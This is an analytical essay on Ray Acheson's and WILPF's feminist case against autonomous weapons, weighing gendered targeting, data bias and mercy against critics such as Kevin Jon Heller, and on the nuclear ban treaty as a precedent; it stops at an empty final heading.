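# Ray Acheson and WILPF on Killer Robots, Patriarchy and the Nuclear Ban

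## WILPF, Ray Acheson and the two disarmament campaigns

Ray Acheson is a writer and disarmament campaigner at the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), where they run its programme on disarmament, Reaching Critical Will. Acheson, who uses they/them pronouns, has worked for two international bans. States adopted the first, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in 2017. The second would outlaw autonomous weapon systems, or "killer robots", which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. No such treaty exists yet. In a text on the University of Southern Denmark's website, Acheson calls both nuclear and autonomous weapons "gendered technologies of violence". They argue that both grow out of a militarised and patriarchal culture, and that campaigners have to confront that culture as well as the weapons.

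WILPF dates from 1915, long before either weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) described it as the world's oldest women's peace organisation in a list of the campaign's leading members. WILPF opposes all war. Human Rights Watch, a partner that coordinated the killer robots campaign until 2021, instead starts from the protection of civilians in wartime, which many people support without objecting to armies.

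Reaching Critical Will does the day-to-day diplomatic work. On its page *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*, the programme lists reports on UN meetings since 2013 and WILPF statements since 2014. Its staff publish a daily report during each meeting, speak at the sessions and lobby governments to support a ban. Most of these talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty forum where any state can block a decision. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* offers the same reporting for that year's ten days of meetings, alongside WILPF's feminist papers.

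### Who holds which role now

Acheson attended the launch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Vienna in 2007, according to The Nation. They later served on its steering group, according to Anti-Capitalist Resistance's author biography, *Ray Acheson*. ICAN won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work to ban nuclear weapons. Acheson's steering role appears to have ended. ICAN's *Annual Report 2025* puts the steering group at eleven members but names only ten, and WILPF is not among those named.

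WILPF's position in Stop Killer Robots has changed too. This coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in October 2012 and had 301 members by the end of 2025. WILPF joined at the founding and sat on the steering committee, which governs the campaign. A September 2023 recruitment notice still listed it among nine committee members (Stop Killer Robots 2023). By May 2025 Acheson (2025) was describing the role in the past tense, writing in *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond* that Reaching Critical Will "served" on the committee for many years. WILPF is not among the committee members in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, or among the twelve organisations listed on the campaign's *About Us* page in October 2026.

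So WILPF left the committee between September 2023 and May 2025. Acheson gives no reason. WILPF stayed in the coalition, since Reaching Critical Will (2026) calls itself a member in its March newsletter. Whether WILPF deserves credit or blame for a campaign policy depends partly on the policy's date, because WILPF helped govern the campaign for more than ten years but no longer does.

Acheson's main job looks steadier. WILPF named them as director of Reaching Critical Will in May 2025, and the programme recommended their work again in March 2026.

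### What the terms mean

*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* (Acheson, 2020) defines them as weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". An armed drone is not a killer robot under either definition, because a person flies it remotely, picks the target and decides when to fire.

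The campaigners' standard is meaningful human control. In Acheson's guide, this means that people control the selection and engagement of targets, including when, where and how they use a weapon, against what or whom, and with what effects.

The two definitions can classify the same weapon differently. Acheson mentions Israel's Iron Dome, which detects and destroys short-range rockets, and the American Patriot and Aegis missile defences. If a system of this kind hits an incoming rocket by itself, after its crew has set the place, the period of operation and the type of target, the Red Cross definition would cover it. WILPF's might not, because people arguably kept control. This matters for a ban because a definition based on the absence of human control already contains most of the objection to killer robots. Anyone who starts from the Red Cross definition still has to say which autonomous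 weapons to prohibit and which to allow under rules.

Acheson uses *patriarchy* more broadly than "rule by men". In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they describe a social order that treats gender as a binary, gives men supremacy within it, and also ranks people by race, sexuality, religion and disability. Acheson counts the killing of men among the harms of patriarchy, as well as the oppression of women. But the definition covers so many kinds of inequality that it is hard to say what evidence would count against an explanation that relies on it.

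Militarised masculinity is a narrower concept, the norm that equates manhood with strength, and strength with readiness to use violence. The 2020 guide uses the phrase "violent masculinity" for much the same idea, a standard that requires "a real man" to be able and willing to use weapons and kill. Acheson adds that not all men accept this standard or live by it.

### Three kinds of claim about gender

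Arguments about gender and disarmament often run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The participation claim is about who takes part in peace processes. WILPF holds that a peace process that women did not help design "remains deficient", and it has demanded that Afghan women have a prominent role in negotiations. A researcher could test this claim by counting delegates and comparing the agreements that different groups reach.

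The impact claim concerns whom a weapon harms. The clearest early example is *Sex and Drone Strikes* (Acheson, Moyes and Nash, 2014), which Reaching Critical Will published with Article 36, a British organisation that works on reducing harm from weapons. The paper examined signs that the United States treated being male as evidence of being a militant. In 2012 the New York Times had reported that officials counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. A presidential aide called the report a "wild oversimplification", and a 2013 policy document denied that the government regarded every such man near a target as a combatant. Acheson, Moyes and Nash replied that this denial did not rule out sex as one component of a target's "signature", the pattern of behaviour and other traits that can trigger a strike on unidentified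 people.

The casualty figures in *Sex and Drone Strikes* do not show whether strikes targeted men because they were men. Of 701 people whom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had identified among the dead in Pakistan by August 2014, 579 were male, or about 83%. Targeting men for their sex would produce a figure like that, but so would accurate strikes on armed groups made up mostly of men. The paper's moral argument does not depend on the figure. It argues that even if most men in an area were militants, it would be wrong to target people by a characteristic they cannot control, because doing so strips part of society of its protection from attack. The paper classifies the practice as gender-based violence, a term that here covers harm to men as well as women, and warns that it set a precedent for weapons with more autonomy in identifying targets.

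The structural claim, that gender norms help explain why people want the weapon at all, is the most ambitious and the most particular to Acheson's work. In *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy*, Acheson calls the association of weapons with power one of the foremost obstacles to disarmament and describes that association as gendered. Establishing the structural claim requires evidence about motives rather than casualties, and rival explanations must be ruled out. Acheson's own guide lists several reasons that supporters of autonomous weapons give: an advantage in battle, faster decisions, more precise targeting, and fewer deaths among their own soldiers.

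The claims are also independent of one another. A government could refuse to buy a weapon whose software mistakes civilian men for fighters without having any view on masculinity. Another government could send an all-female delegation to Geneva to defend the same weapon.

### The texts, and how the demand grew

Acheson's main writings on the subject, with the WILPF documents that belong beside them, run as follows.

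- October 2014: *Sex and Drone Strikes*, with Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, on the use of maleness as a marker of militancy.
- March 2019: *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots*, a handbook for activists, which reached its third edition in January 2020.
- "Gender and Bias", a chapter on how gender norms and biased data bear on autonomous weapons.
- October 2020: two papers, *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* and *Autonomous Weapons and Gender-Based Violence*. Acheson (2020), in *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems*, presents the first as an account of the weapons as products of wider structures of violence, and the second as a study of their links to sexual and other gendered violence.
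- 2021: *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy*, a book on nuclear weapons and the campaign to ban them.
- 2022: *Abolishing State Violence*, a book that extends the case for abolition from bombs to borders and prisons.
- May 2024: WILPF's *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a short statement of concerns and recommendations.
- April 2025: *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, an 18-page submission by Acheson on military AI.

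In the 2020 guide, WILPF's central request to governments was a legally binding treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Acheson noted that this was also the campaign's main demand.

Four years later, in a 2024 submission, WILPF repeated this request and asked for much more. The submission ends with a call to "dismantle the structures of state violence as a whole". WILPF also urged states, activists and tech workers to prevent militaries and police forces from using AI-enabled technologies, and named software-generated kill lists among the practices to stop. One of its examples was Lavender, an Israeli system that generates lists of people to target. WILPF cited reports that humans checked these lists only to make sure the targets were men. Depending on its wording, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover a system with this kind of human check,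 which gives WILPF a practical reason to ask for more than the treaty.

In April 2025 Acheson turned the wider concern into a formal demand that states refrain from using AI in the military domain and pursue a global prohibition on it. Acheson argued that regulation would not be enough, given the profits and power at stake. The demand went further than WILPF's in 2024, but the change was smaller than the headline demands suggest, because WILPF already wanted people to work against military AI in general. The UN's 2024 resolution had also invited views on military AI with a focus on areas *other than* lethal autonomous weapons, so a submission only about killer robots would not have addressed the request.

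Still, a ban on all military AI is much harder to defend than a ban on killer robots. Acheson's first argument in the submission is that decisions to use force need human emotion and judgement, which software lacks. This applies directly to target selection but has little to do with a program that schedules truck repairs or translates a manual. To oppose uses like those, Acheson has to rely on other arguments, about personal data, the energy and water that data centres consume, and an industry that profits from war. These objections also apply to much civilian AI. Acheson accepts that implication and recommends reducing the overall use of AI.

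A month later, in *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond*, Acheson also included the police, calling for a prohibition on "the military or police use of AI". Stop Killer Robots widened its work in 2025 to cover AI-enabled targeting, but kept a treaty on autonomous weapons as its main goal.

WILPF's own bodies continued to make the demand in 2026. In its unsigned March newsletter, Reaching Critical Will urged companies to end their contracts with militaries, police and border agencies, and governments to stop integrating AI into their armed forces. It also recommended *Autonomous Weapons and Patriarchy* to readers, more than five years after the paper's publication. In May the Disarmament Working Group of WILPF (2026) connected the subjects of the two campaigns, warning that the use of AI in nuclear command and control moves nuclear policy further from democratic accountability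 and human responsibility.

Governments are far from adopting the prohibition that Acheson asked for. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the next stage of the UN process to which the 2025 submission contributed. The meeting's mandate was to share views on the Secretary-General's report.

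## The argument that killer robots are products of patriarchy

Acheson makes four separate claims in calling killer robots patriarchal. The first is that a masculine military culture produces the weapons. The second is that the weapons will treat men as fighters because they are men. The third is that biased data will make the weapons err more often against some groups than others, and the fourth is that machines lack the mercy that sometimes holds a soldier back. Only the first claim depends on a theory of patriarchy, so someone who rejects the theory could still accept the other three.

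### Where the weapons come from

Acheson's claim about the origins of killer robots starts from the sociologist Judy Wajcman's argument that technology "embodies a culture or set of social relations", including relations between the sexes. In the Center for War Studies' *Feminist and Queer Perspectives on the Violence of Weaponised Security*, Acheson adds that people develop weapons mainly within a framework of militarised masculinity. On this argument, the weapons will embody the ways of thinking found in that framework, including assumptions about who is dangerous.

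Wajcman's premise is easy to accept in a modest form. Chandler (2022), summarising research for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that apparently neutral terms such as "rationality" and "data" reproduce ideas about gender. But a culture can shape a product without being the reason people want it. If engineers in a sexist society design seat belts around male bodies, people still buy the cars to get to work. Acheson's argument needs the stronger claim that gender norms help explain why people want killer robots.

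Remote killing is an awkward case for that link. Acheson's guide lists courage among the qualities that the dominant idea of masculinity equates with violence, but launching a robot from a safe distance takes very little courage, so robots would be an odd choice for armies that wanted weapons to prove their manhood. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou made a similar point about drones in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013), where he argued that killing without any risk of dying breaks with the traditional military ethic of bravery and sacrifice.

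Acheson treats detachment as part of the masculine ideal. The guide argues that military training already breaks down recruits' moral inhibitions and builds a masculinity without empathy. By this reasoning, a machine with no empathy at all would be the "pinnacle" of such a force and would complete the separation of soldiers from the battlefield that drones began.

This argument is coherent and may be true, but the theory can explain a bayonet charge as masculine courage and a drone strike as cool, masculine technical control, so neither counts against it. Acheson also holds that the masculine framework persists whatever the gender of the individual engineers, so a weapons laboratory run by women would not count against the theory either.

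A simpler explanation than patriarchy is military advantage. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller attributes the race for these weapons to much the same advantages that Acheson's guide lists, such as speed and precision. Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, is one of the weapons' main academic defenders, so the two sides agree on this point.

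Military advantage also predicts that states able to build the weapons will want to keep them and that other states will want a ban. Acheson's own descriptions roughly fit this prediction. The guide lists governments "with less-advanced militaries" among the supporters of a ban. Acheson (2018), in *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, names the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia as the states that called any concrete action "premature" at that year's August talks. Patriarchy, as Acheson defines it, exists in both groups of countries, so it cannot by itself explain why they disagree.

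Acheson could reply that the desire for military advantage itself needs explaining. Heller quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", which fits a theory of masculine dominance at least as well as one of prudent defence. The reply is fair, but it would apply equally to any weapon, including a torpedo, so speed and cost would still be needed to explain why states want autonomy in particular.

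The two explanations predict different things in some possible cases. Acheson's would gain support if militaries kept paying for autonomous weapons that performed worse than crewed ones, and officers defended them in the language of toughness and status. Evidence that states with similar enemies and budgets but very different gender norms bought much the same weapons would count against it. Without such a comparison, the claim works better as an interpretation of what the weapons mean than as an explanation of why states build them.

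### Men as targets

The claim about targeting has firmer evidence. Its premises are that militaries already treat being male as a sign of being a fighter, and that an autonomous weapon would do the same automatically. The claim does not require the attacker to hate men. In the 2025 submission, Acheson describes gender as a proxy for identifying militants and distinguishes this from a motive for the attack.

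The American "signature strike" on unidentified people is the precedent. Drawing on documents that The Intercept published in 2015, Acheson describes how analysts collected video feeds, emails, social media posts and mobile phone data, and used algorithms to search them for patterns. According to Acheson's 2018 article, "military-age male" was already one of the identifiers. An autonomous weapon would need a target profile, a set of sensor readings such as shape, heat or biometric data that it treats as a target. Acheson fears that the profile would include the analyst's assumptions and that nobody would be present to question them.

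Suppose a village has 250 men of fighting age, and 10 of them are its only fighters. An attacker programs a weapon to target every man of fighting age. Even if its sensors work perfectly and it never mistakes a woman or a child for a man, 240 of the 250 people it targets, or 96%, are civilians.

Suppose that the attacker tells the weapon to flag only fighters, and that the software wrongly flags 2% of the 990 civilians. That puts about 20 civilians in danger. Better sensors and data could bring the 20 down towards zero, but they would not help the 240, because the software made no mistake about them and the harm came from the category that a person chose. *Algorithmic Warfare* argues that claims of accuracy in American targeting confuse how reliably a weapon hits its designated target with how someone decided who was a legitimate target.

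A defender of autonomous weapons would say that no lawful military could use such a crude filter, since the laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters. A realistic profile would combine sex with other signs. If the 10 fighters and 20 other men are the only villagers carrying rifles, a filter for "man with a rifle" flags 30 people, and a filter for "person with a rifle" flags the same 30. So the objection to gendered targeting matters most where sex strongly affects who is targeted.

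Israeli intelligence officers reportedly relied heavily on a person's sex when they checked targets in Gaza. WILPF later cited an investigation of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, that the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published in April 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 by how many suspicious characteristics they matched, and its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people. Officers knew that the system was only 90% accurate, but they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds, according to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts.

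According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Israeli military replied that the data is only advisory and that humans still make the key targeting decisions. This does not contradict the officers, because a person who approves a strike after 20 seconds has still made the decision.

The reported check of a target's sex could catch a mistake only if the wrongly marked person was not a man. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives examples of Lavender's errors, such as marking someone who shares a name with a Hamas member or who has inherited a phone number. The check would not catch either error if that person was a man. If the 10% error rate held across a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were wrongly included.

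Acheson's 2025 submission overstates the report a little by calling the check on sex the "only" human supervision, where the summaries use "mostly" and "often". Lavender is also not a killer robot, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* notes that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. If the officers' accounts are right, a person applied the gendered shortcut while supposedly supervising the machine. This is good evidence that militaries use maleness as a proxy, but weaker evidence that keeping a human in the process prevents it.

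### Biased data

Acheson's third claim is that autonomous weapons would mistakenly kill members of some groups more often, because software performs worse on groups that are poorly represented in the data it learns from. The main evidence is from civilian products. WILPF's 2024 submission mentions facial recognition that works poorly for people of colour, voice recognition that works poorly for women, and image software that labels anyone standing in a kitchen as a woman.

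The best-known measurement of this bias is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that Acheson cites. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Those products are long out of date. Acheson also cites a 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, which found that all three companies had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women after the first study named them. The two studies show that this kind of bias can be severe, and that developers can reduce it when someone measures and publicizes it.

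Bias can add to the harm of a gendered target category. Suppose that 250 of the invented villagers are adult women, and that the software misreads their gender at the highest error rate reported in *Gender Shades*. The weapon would misclassify about 87 of them as men and target them too. Correcting the bias would spare those women, but the 240 civilian men would still be targets.

Bias alone is therefore a stronger argument for better systems than for a ban. UNIDIR (2024) recommends that states correct biases in data and algorithms, pay for representative datasets, audit military AI and add gender reviews to their legal reviews of new weapons. If biased data were the whole problem, those measures would be the right response, and a well-audited killer robot would be acceptable.

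Acheson first replies that governments and companies are losing interest in the repairs. The 2025 submission reports that an American standards agency removed "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with the country's AI Safety Institute. This is a reason to distrust one government's promises at one time, but policies change. Acheson's second and more serious reply is that a government could deliberately program a weapon to kill people of a certain ethnicity, religion or sex. An audit would not help then, because the government would want the weapon to discriminate.

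Soldiers have biases too, and Heller describes experiments that measured such biases. In one series, Joshua Correll and colleagues showed police officers brief images of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects. The officers mistakenly shot Black men far more often. They needed less certainty before shooting a Black man, although they were no worse at seeing what he was holding. Kevin Fleming and colleagues ran a similar test on American military cadets, who more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. All the faces in that study were male, so it measured ethnic bias but not whether cadets are quicker to shoot men than women.

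Heller (2025) argues in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that militaries will find software easier to correct than soldiers. He says a machine can train on far more situations, without fear or exhaustion. Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war who oppose autonomous weapons, object that developers train these systems on limited and sometimes synthetic data, and that small differences between the training data and a real battlefield can cause the software to make errors. Settling this would require comparing soldiers and software on the same targets under the same conditions. The legal scholar Marta Bo, to whom Heller is also responding, points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

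### Mercy, rage and rape

Advocates of autonomous weapons say that machines will not panic, take revenge or rape. Acheson replies that machines will not show mercy or question an order either, and would massacre a village "without hesitation" if a commander programmed them to. The guide calls it a "myth" that autonomous weapons would not rape, because states and armed groups already order soldiers to rape and could program a machine to do the same.

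That rebuttal covers only part of the problem. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood distinguishes rape that commanders order from rape that they merely tolerate, and her work suggests that the tolerated kind is common. A machine could in principle carry out an order to rape, but it has no impulse of its own to do so, so the advocates are right that replacing soldiers with machines would remove some of the danger.

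The benefit is probably small, though. Soldiers have the opportunity to rape when they search houses, hold prisoners or occupy a town, and drones and missile batteries don't replace them in those tasks. For the same reason, Acheson's robot programmed to rape is unlikely, and none of the existing systems that the guide lists looks capable of it.

Acheson's better argument is that war raises the risk of sexual violence throughout a society, so weapons that make war easier to start could lead to more of it even if the weapons themselves never commit it. Heller, who rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, calls the worry about easier wars the most persuasive of them. He adds that it applies to most weapons of the past century.

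Heller argues in his 2023 article that critics who appeal to mercy compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger. Much modern killing happens at a distance, where the attacker never sees a face. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan alone. He thinks soldiers obey unlawful orders more often than they refuse them, while engineers might program a machine never to fire on anyone it identifies as a civilian.

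Mercy can also endanger the soldiers who show it. Heller retells a story from Anzio in the Second World War, in which British soldiers found a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was displeased, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

The charge of idealising soldiers does not quite fit Acheson, who writes plainly in the guide that human beings are fallible, violent and capable of breaking the law. But two of Acheson's claims are in tension. In explaining the origins of killer robots, Acheson claims that military training strips recruits of empathy, while the claim about mercy relies on the empathy that remains. The more thoroughly armies strip soldiers of empathy, the less there is to lose by replacing them. Acheson can reply that the training never works completely, which is surely right, but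 then the argument depends on how often the remaining empathy saves someone.

Heller's proposed safeguard also has a weakness, because a government that wants a massacre will not install software that forbids one. Some of its soldiers might refuse to take part, even if most would obey, but a fully automated force removes that chance.

Schwarz and Renic deny that critics of the weapons believe in human goodness. They argue that people wrote the laws of war for flawed human beings who can understand what it means to kill, and that a machine cannot understand this however well it performs. They also reverse Heller's complaint, accusing him of comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. One of his figures, a detection rate of nearly 95% for weapons, came from a promotional video for a product that finds concealed guns in places like shopping malls. As an example of existing AI targeting,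 they cite Project Maven, an American system with which a person could approve up to 80 targets an hour. In an earlier article, *Crimes of Dispassion*, they warn that cold, systematic killing can lead to more violence, which would make the absence of rage a weak safeguard.

Heller concedes in his 2025 answer that companies exaggerate. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would. If machines never reach that level, he says, he will happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He challenges his critics to say whether any evidence could change their minds. Some of Acheson's opposition seems not to depend on evidence, since their guide says that giving machines the power to kill people "crosses a moral line". That is a respectable position, but anyone who holds it has to accept that more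 civilians might die as a result if the machines become good enough.

Heller's argument is weaker on where human judgement should go. He would move it from the moment of attack to when people program and certify the weapon, because they are then rested and have time to think. But this is also when someone would choose the "adult male" filter. The reported American practice of counting military-age men in strike zones as combatants was a policy, which officials could adopt without being under the pressure of combat. Calm may reduce panic and fatigue, but there is little reason to expect it to remove an assumption that everyone in the room shares. The feminist argument addresses such shared assumptions, which Heller's psychology of combat leaves out.

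Some critics think that setting humans against machines frames the debate badly. Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, argues that the "human" in debates about human control resembles a rational white Western man, and that these debates leave out the people most likely to live under the weapons. Jones (2018), in *A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, objects on feminist grounds to treating killer robots as exceptional. She would instead examine how people delegate killing to many technologies along a spectrum from human to machine, and she argues that the distinction between civil and military technology cannot be maintained.

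Lavender supports her analysis, so it fits Acheson's later call to prohibit all military AI. But a treaty has to specify which weapons states may not have, and it is not obvious where to draw that line on a spectrum.

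## The nuclear ban as a precedent

Acheson and their allies have already won a ban on nuclear weapons that the states owning them opposed. States adopted the TPNW in 2017 with no nuclear-armed state present. Whether that victory shows how to win a ban on killer robots depends on why the nuclear campaign succeeded.

### How the treaty came about

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five states to have nuclear weapons and commits its members to pursue disarmament. By the late 2000s, many of the other members had lost patience. *Reviving Hopes for Nuclear Disarmament* (Gibbons, 2021) reviews Acheson's *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy* and a history of the nuclear ban treaty by Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped lead the effort to ban the weapons. Both books describe repeated disappointments. NPT members agreed on 13 disarmament steps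 in 2000 and 64 actions in 2010, but little came of either. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body, had produced no new agreement since 1996.

Some diplomats who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions wanted to try the same method for nuclear weapons. The method, now known as humanitarian disarmament, focuses on what a weapon does to people rather than its effect on the military balance. Norway funded campaign groups and in March 2013 hosted a conference in Oslo, where delegations from 127 states discussed the effects of nuclear explosions on bodies, communities and the environment. Mexico and Austria held two more conferences in 2014. ICAN's delegations included survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and of nuclear tests in Australia, the Pacific and Kazakhstan, according to *The back story of the ban treaty* (2022) by IPPNW, the international doctors' organisation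 that launched ICAN.

The five nuclear-weapon states boycotted the Oslo conference and jointly complained that it would distract from their own approach to disarmament. Acheson and Kmentt think such behaviour strengthened the movement. At the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to seek a legal instrument to stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons, and more than 100 countries eventually endorsed the pledge.

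The supporters then moved to a forum where the nuclear powers had no veto. NPT review meetings and the Conference on Disarmament work by consensus, but the UN General Assembly can decide by vote. In 2016 a UN working group recommended that the Assembly mandate negotiations, which took place the next year under the Assembly's rules. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations. Kmentt argues that the possibility of a vote makes agreement more likely, because a strict consensus rule encourages a "veto-mindset". On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Abolishing nuclear weapons*. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

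The treaty bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. In its preamble, members recognise that ionising radiation disproportionately harms women and girls, and commit to supporting women's participation in disarmament. Article 6 requires members to give age- and gender-sensitive assistance to people under their jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. *Examining 'gender-sensitive' approaches to nuclear weapons policy* (Brown and Considine, 2022) calls the treaty the first international one to acknowledge in its text that the effects of nuclear weapons are gendered.

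These provisions cover whom the weapon harms and who takes part in disarmament. None of them mentions masculinity or suggests why states want the bomb, and the structural claim is absent from the treaty that Acheson helped to win. In *Mobilizing Feminist Action for Nuclear Abolition*, Acheson (2023) calls the treaty "light-years ahead" of other nuclear agreements, but concedes that governments have not considered norms such as militarised masculinity "to any meaningful degree".

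By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 states parties, and another 26 had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together these are just over half the world's countries. At least 21 of the 122 states that voted for the treaty have never signed it. IPPNW counted 60 ratifications in April 2022, so membership has since grown by about three states a year.

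The members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration challenging "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, Arete News reported in *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026), the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki lists gender among the areas where the conference made progress.

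### Why ban supporters sounded "emotional"

The gender analysis in Acheson's history goes back to Carol Cohn, an American scholar who studied nuclear strategists in the 1980s. She found that they discussed mass killing in bland abstractions and sexual metaphors, such as "deep penetration". In later work with Sara Ruddick and Felicity Ruby, she described the code behind this language, in which people tend to associate strength, reason and seriousness with masculinity, associate weakness, emotion and fantasy with femininity, and value the masculine qualities more. This makes nuclear weapons seem rational and strong, and disarmament weak and naive. One of their examples, which Acheson repeats, is an Indian nationalist leader's explanation of his country's 1998 nuclear tests: "We had to prove that we are not eunuchs."

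In Cohn's best-known story, from her 1993 essay *Wars, Wimps and Women*, a male physicist remembers modelling a nuclear attack with colleagues. They changed some assumptions, and the estimate of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million. The others were nodding approvingly when he suddenly heard what they were saying and blurted out, "Only thirty million!" He told Cohn that when the room went silent and nobody looked at him, he felt like a woman.

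The physicist had broken a rule about what a serious person may say, and nobody in that room had argued with him. The rule applies to women too. Brown and Considine cite a 2019 study by Heather Hurlburt and colleagues in which women working in American nuclear policy described giving up arguments for disarmament to fit in.

Acheson explains opposition to the ban with the same code. *Women and the ban the bomb movement* (Acheson, 2017), published during the negotiations, lists words that opponents used about the treaty's supporters, including "ignorant" and "emotional". The opponents called their own approach "realistic" and "pragmatic". Acheson reads this as an attempt to feminise the supporters and so avoid taking them seriously.

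The words alone do not prove that reading. People also call each other unrealistic in arguments about tax, and a diplomat who believes that deterrence prevents war would call a ban unrealistic no matter who proposed it. Cohn's physicist is better evidence, because he made no policy proposal and still felt that he had lost standing as a man.

Acheson applies nearly all of the analysis to autonomous weapons. The claim that a machine fights better because it has no feelings treats emotion as a defect, which fits Cohn's code well. Acheson also connects autonomous weapons directly to nuclear ones. Some supporters of nuclear disarmament try to sound credible by promising that other arms, including autonomous weapons, can replace the bomb. Acheson objects that this promise does not challenge the belief that security comes from weapons.

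### The precedent as an argument

Set out in steps, the case for repeating the nuclear campaign looks like this:

- States were able to ban nuclear weapons because many of them had come to see the weapon differently.
- Gender analysis helped to change how they saw it.
- The debate about autonomous weapons has the same structure.
- So the same analysis, and the same move to a forum without a veto, should produce a ban on autonomous weapons.

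The history mostly supports the claim about changed perceptions. But the states that changed their minds had no nuclear weapons to give up, and many had wanted disarmament for decades. The conferences changed what these states thought they could do about it. Kmentt recalls that diplomats first saw a ban treaty as attractive but unlikely and politically risky. By 2017 they believed they could prohibit nuclear weapons without the consent of the nuclear-armed states, which had not changed their own view of the weapons.

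Kmentt's book helps to check how much gender analysis contributed, because he saw the same events from the government side. According to Gibbons, Acheson opens with several theories, including patriarchy, colonialism, racism and political economy, and returns to them to explain why some people embraced the ban and others resisted it. Kmentt uses less theory and returns often to human security, which puts people's needs and safety first. Gibbons finds that both books discuss wider participation in nuclear debates, the mistakes of the nuclear powers, and the growing role of non-governmental and international organisations, but does not list gender analysis as a shared theme.

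Kmentt does give campaigners a lot of credit. IPPNW quotes him as writing that "without ICAN's advocacy there would be no TPNW". But he credits them with mobilising public support and turning Austria's pledge into a campaign tool. IPPNW's reviewer is more sympathetic to Acheson's thesis and finds it convincing that ICAN's work had feminist roots, but IPPNW launched ICAN, so it is not a neutral judge.

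In a 2023 article, Acheson attributes the treaty "largely" to "leadership from women, queer people, and the global South", and adds that their rejection of the nuclear powers' idea of security was instrumental. The claim about leadership could be true even if no delegate knew of Cohn's work. The claim about security is closer to what would have to be true for the treaty to serve as a precedent, but the evidence for it is mainly Acheson's own account as a participant.

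The earlier bans are a bigger problem for the claim. States adopted the landmine treaty in 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty in 2008 after campaigns about human harm, and the campaign for the nuclear ban took its method from those campaigns. If that method worked twice without a theory of masculinity at its centre, the theory probably wasn't necessary the third time. The theory may still have helped campaigners recognise ridicule as a tactic and carry on despite it, which is a smaller claim that Acheson is well placed to make.

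Governments can also adopt the language of gender without changing their weapons policy. Brown and Considine read 49 official NPT texts from 2016 to 2020 that mentioned gender, men or women. Almost all of them combined a general call for a "gender perspective" with a call for more women to take part. They rarely mentioned men except in contrast to women, and mostly left out masculinity. Canada, for instance, asked for engagement "by civil society, and by women", which implied that women were not already there as diplomats. Canada could fund work on gender and promote a feminist foreign policy while staying in NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence. Acheson makes a similar complaint about the Obama administration, which had women in senior national security posts and still lobbied allies to reject the ban.

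### Two different weapons

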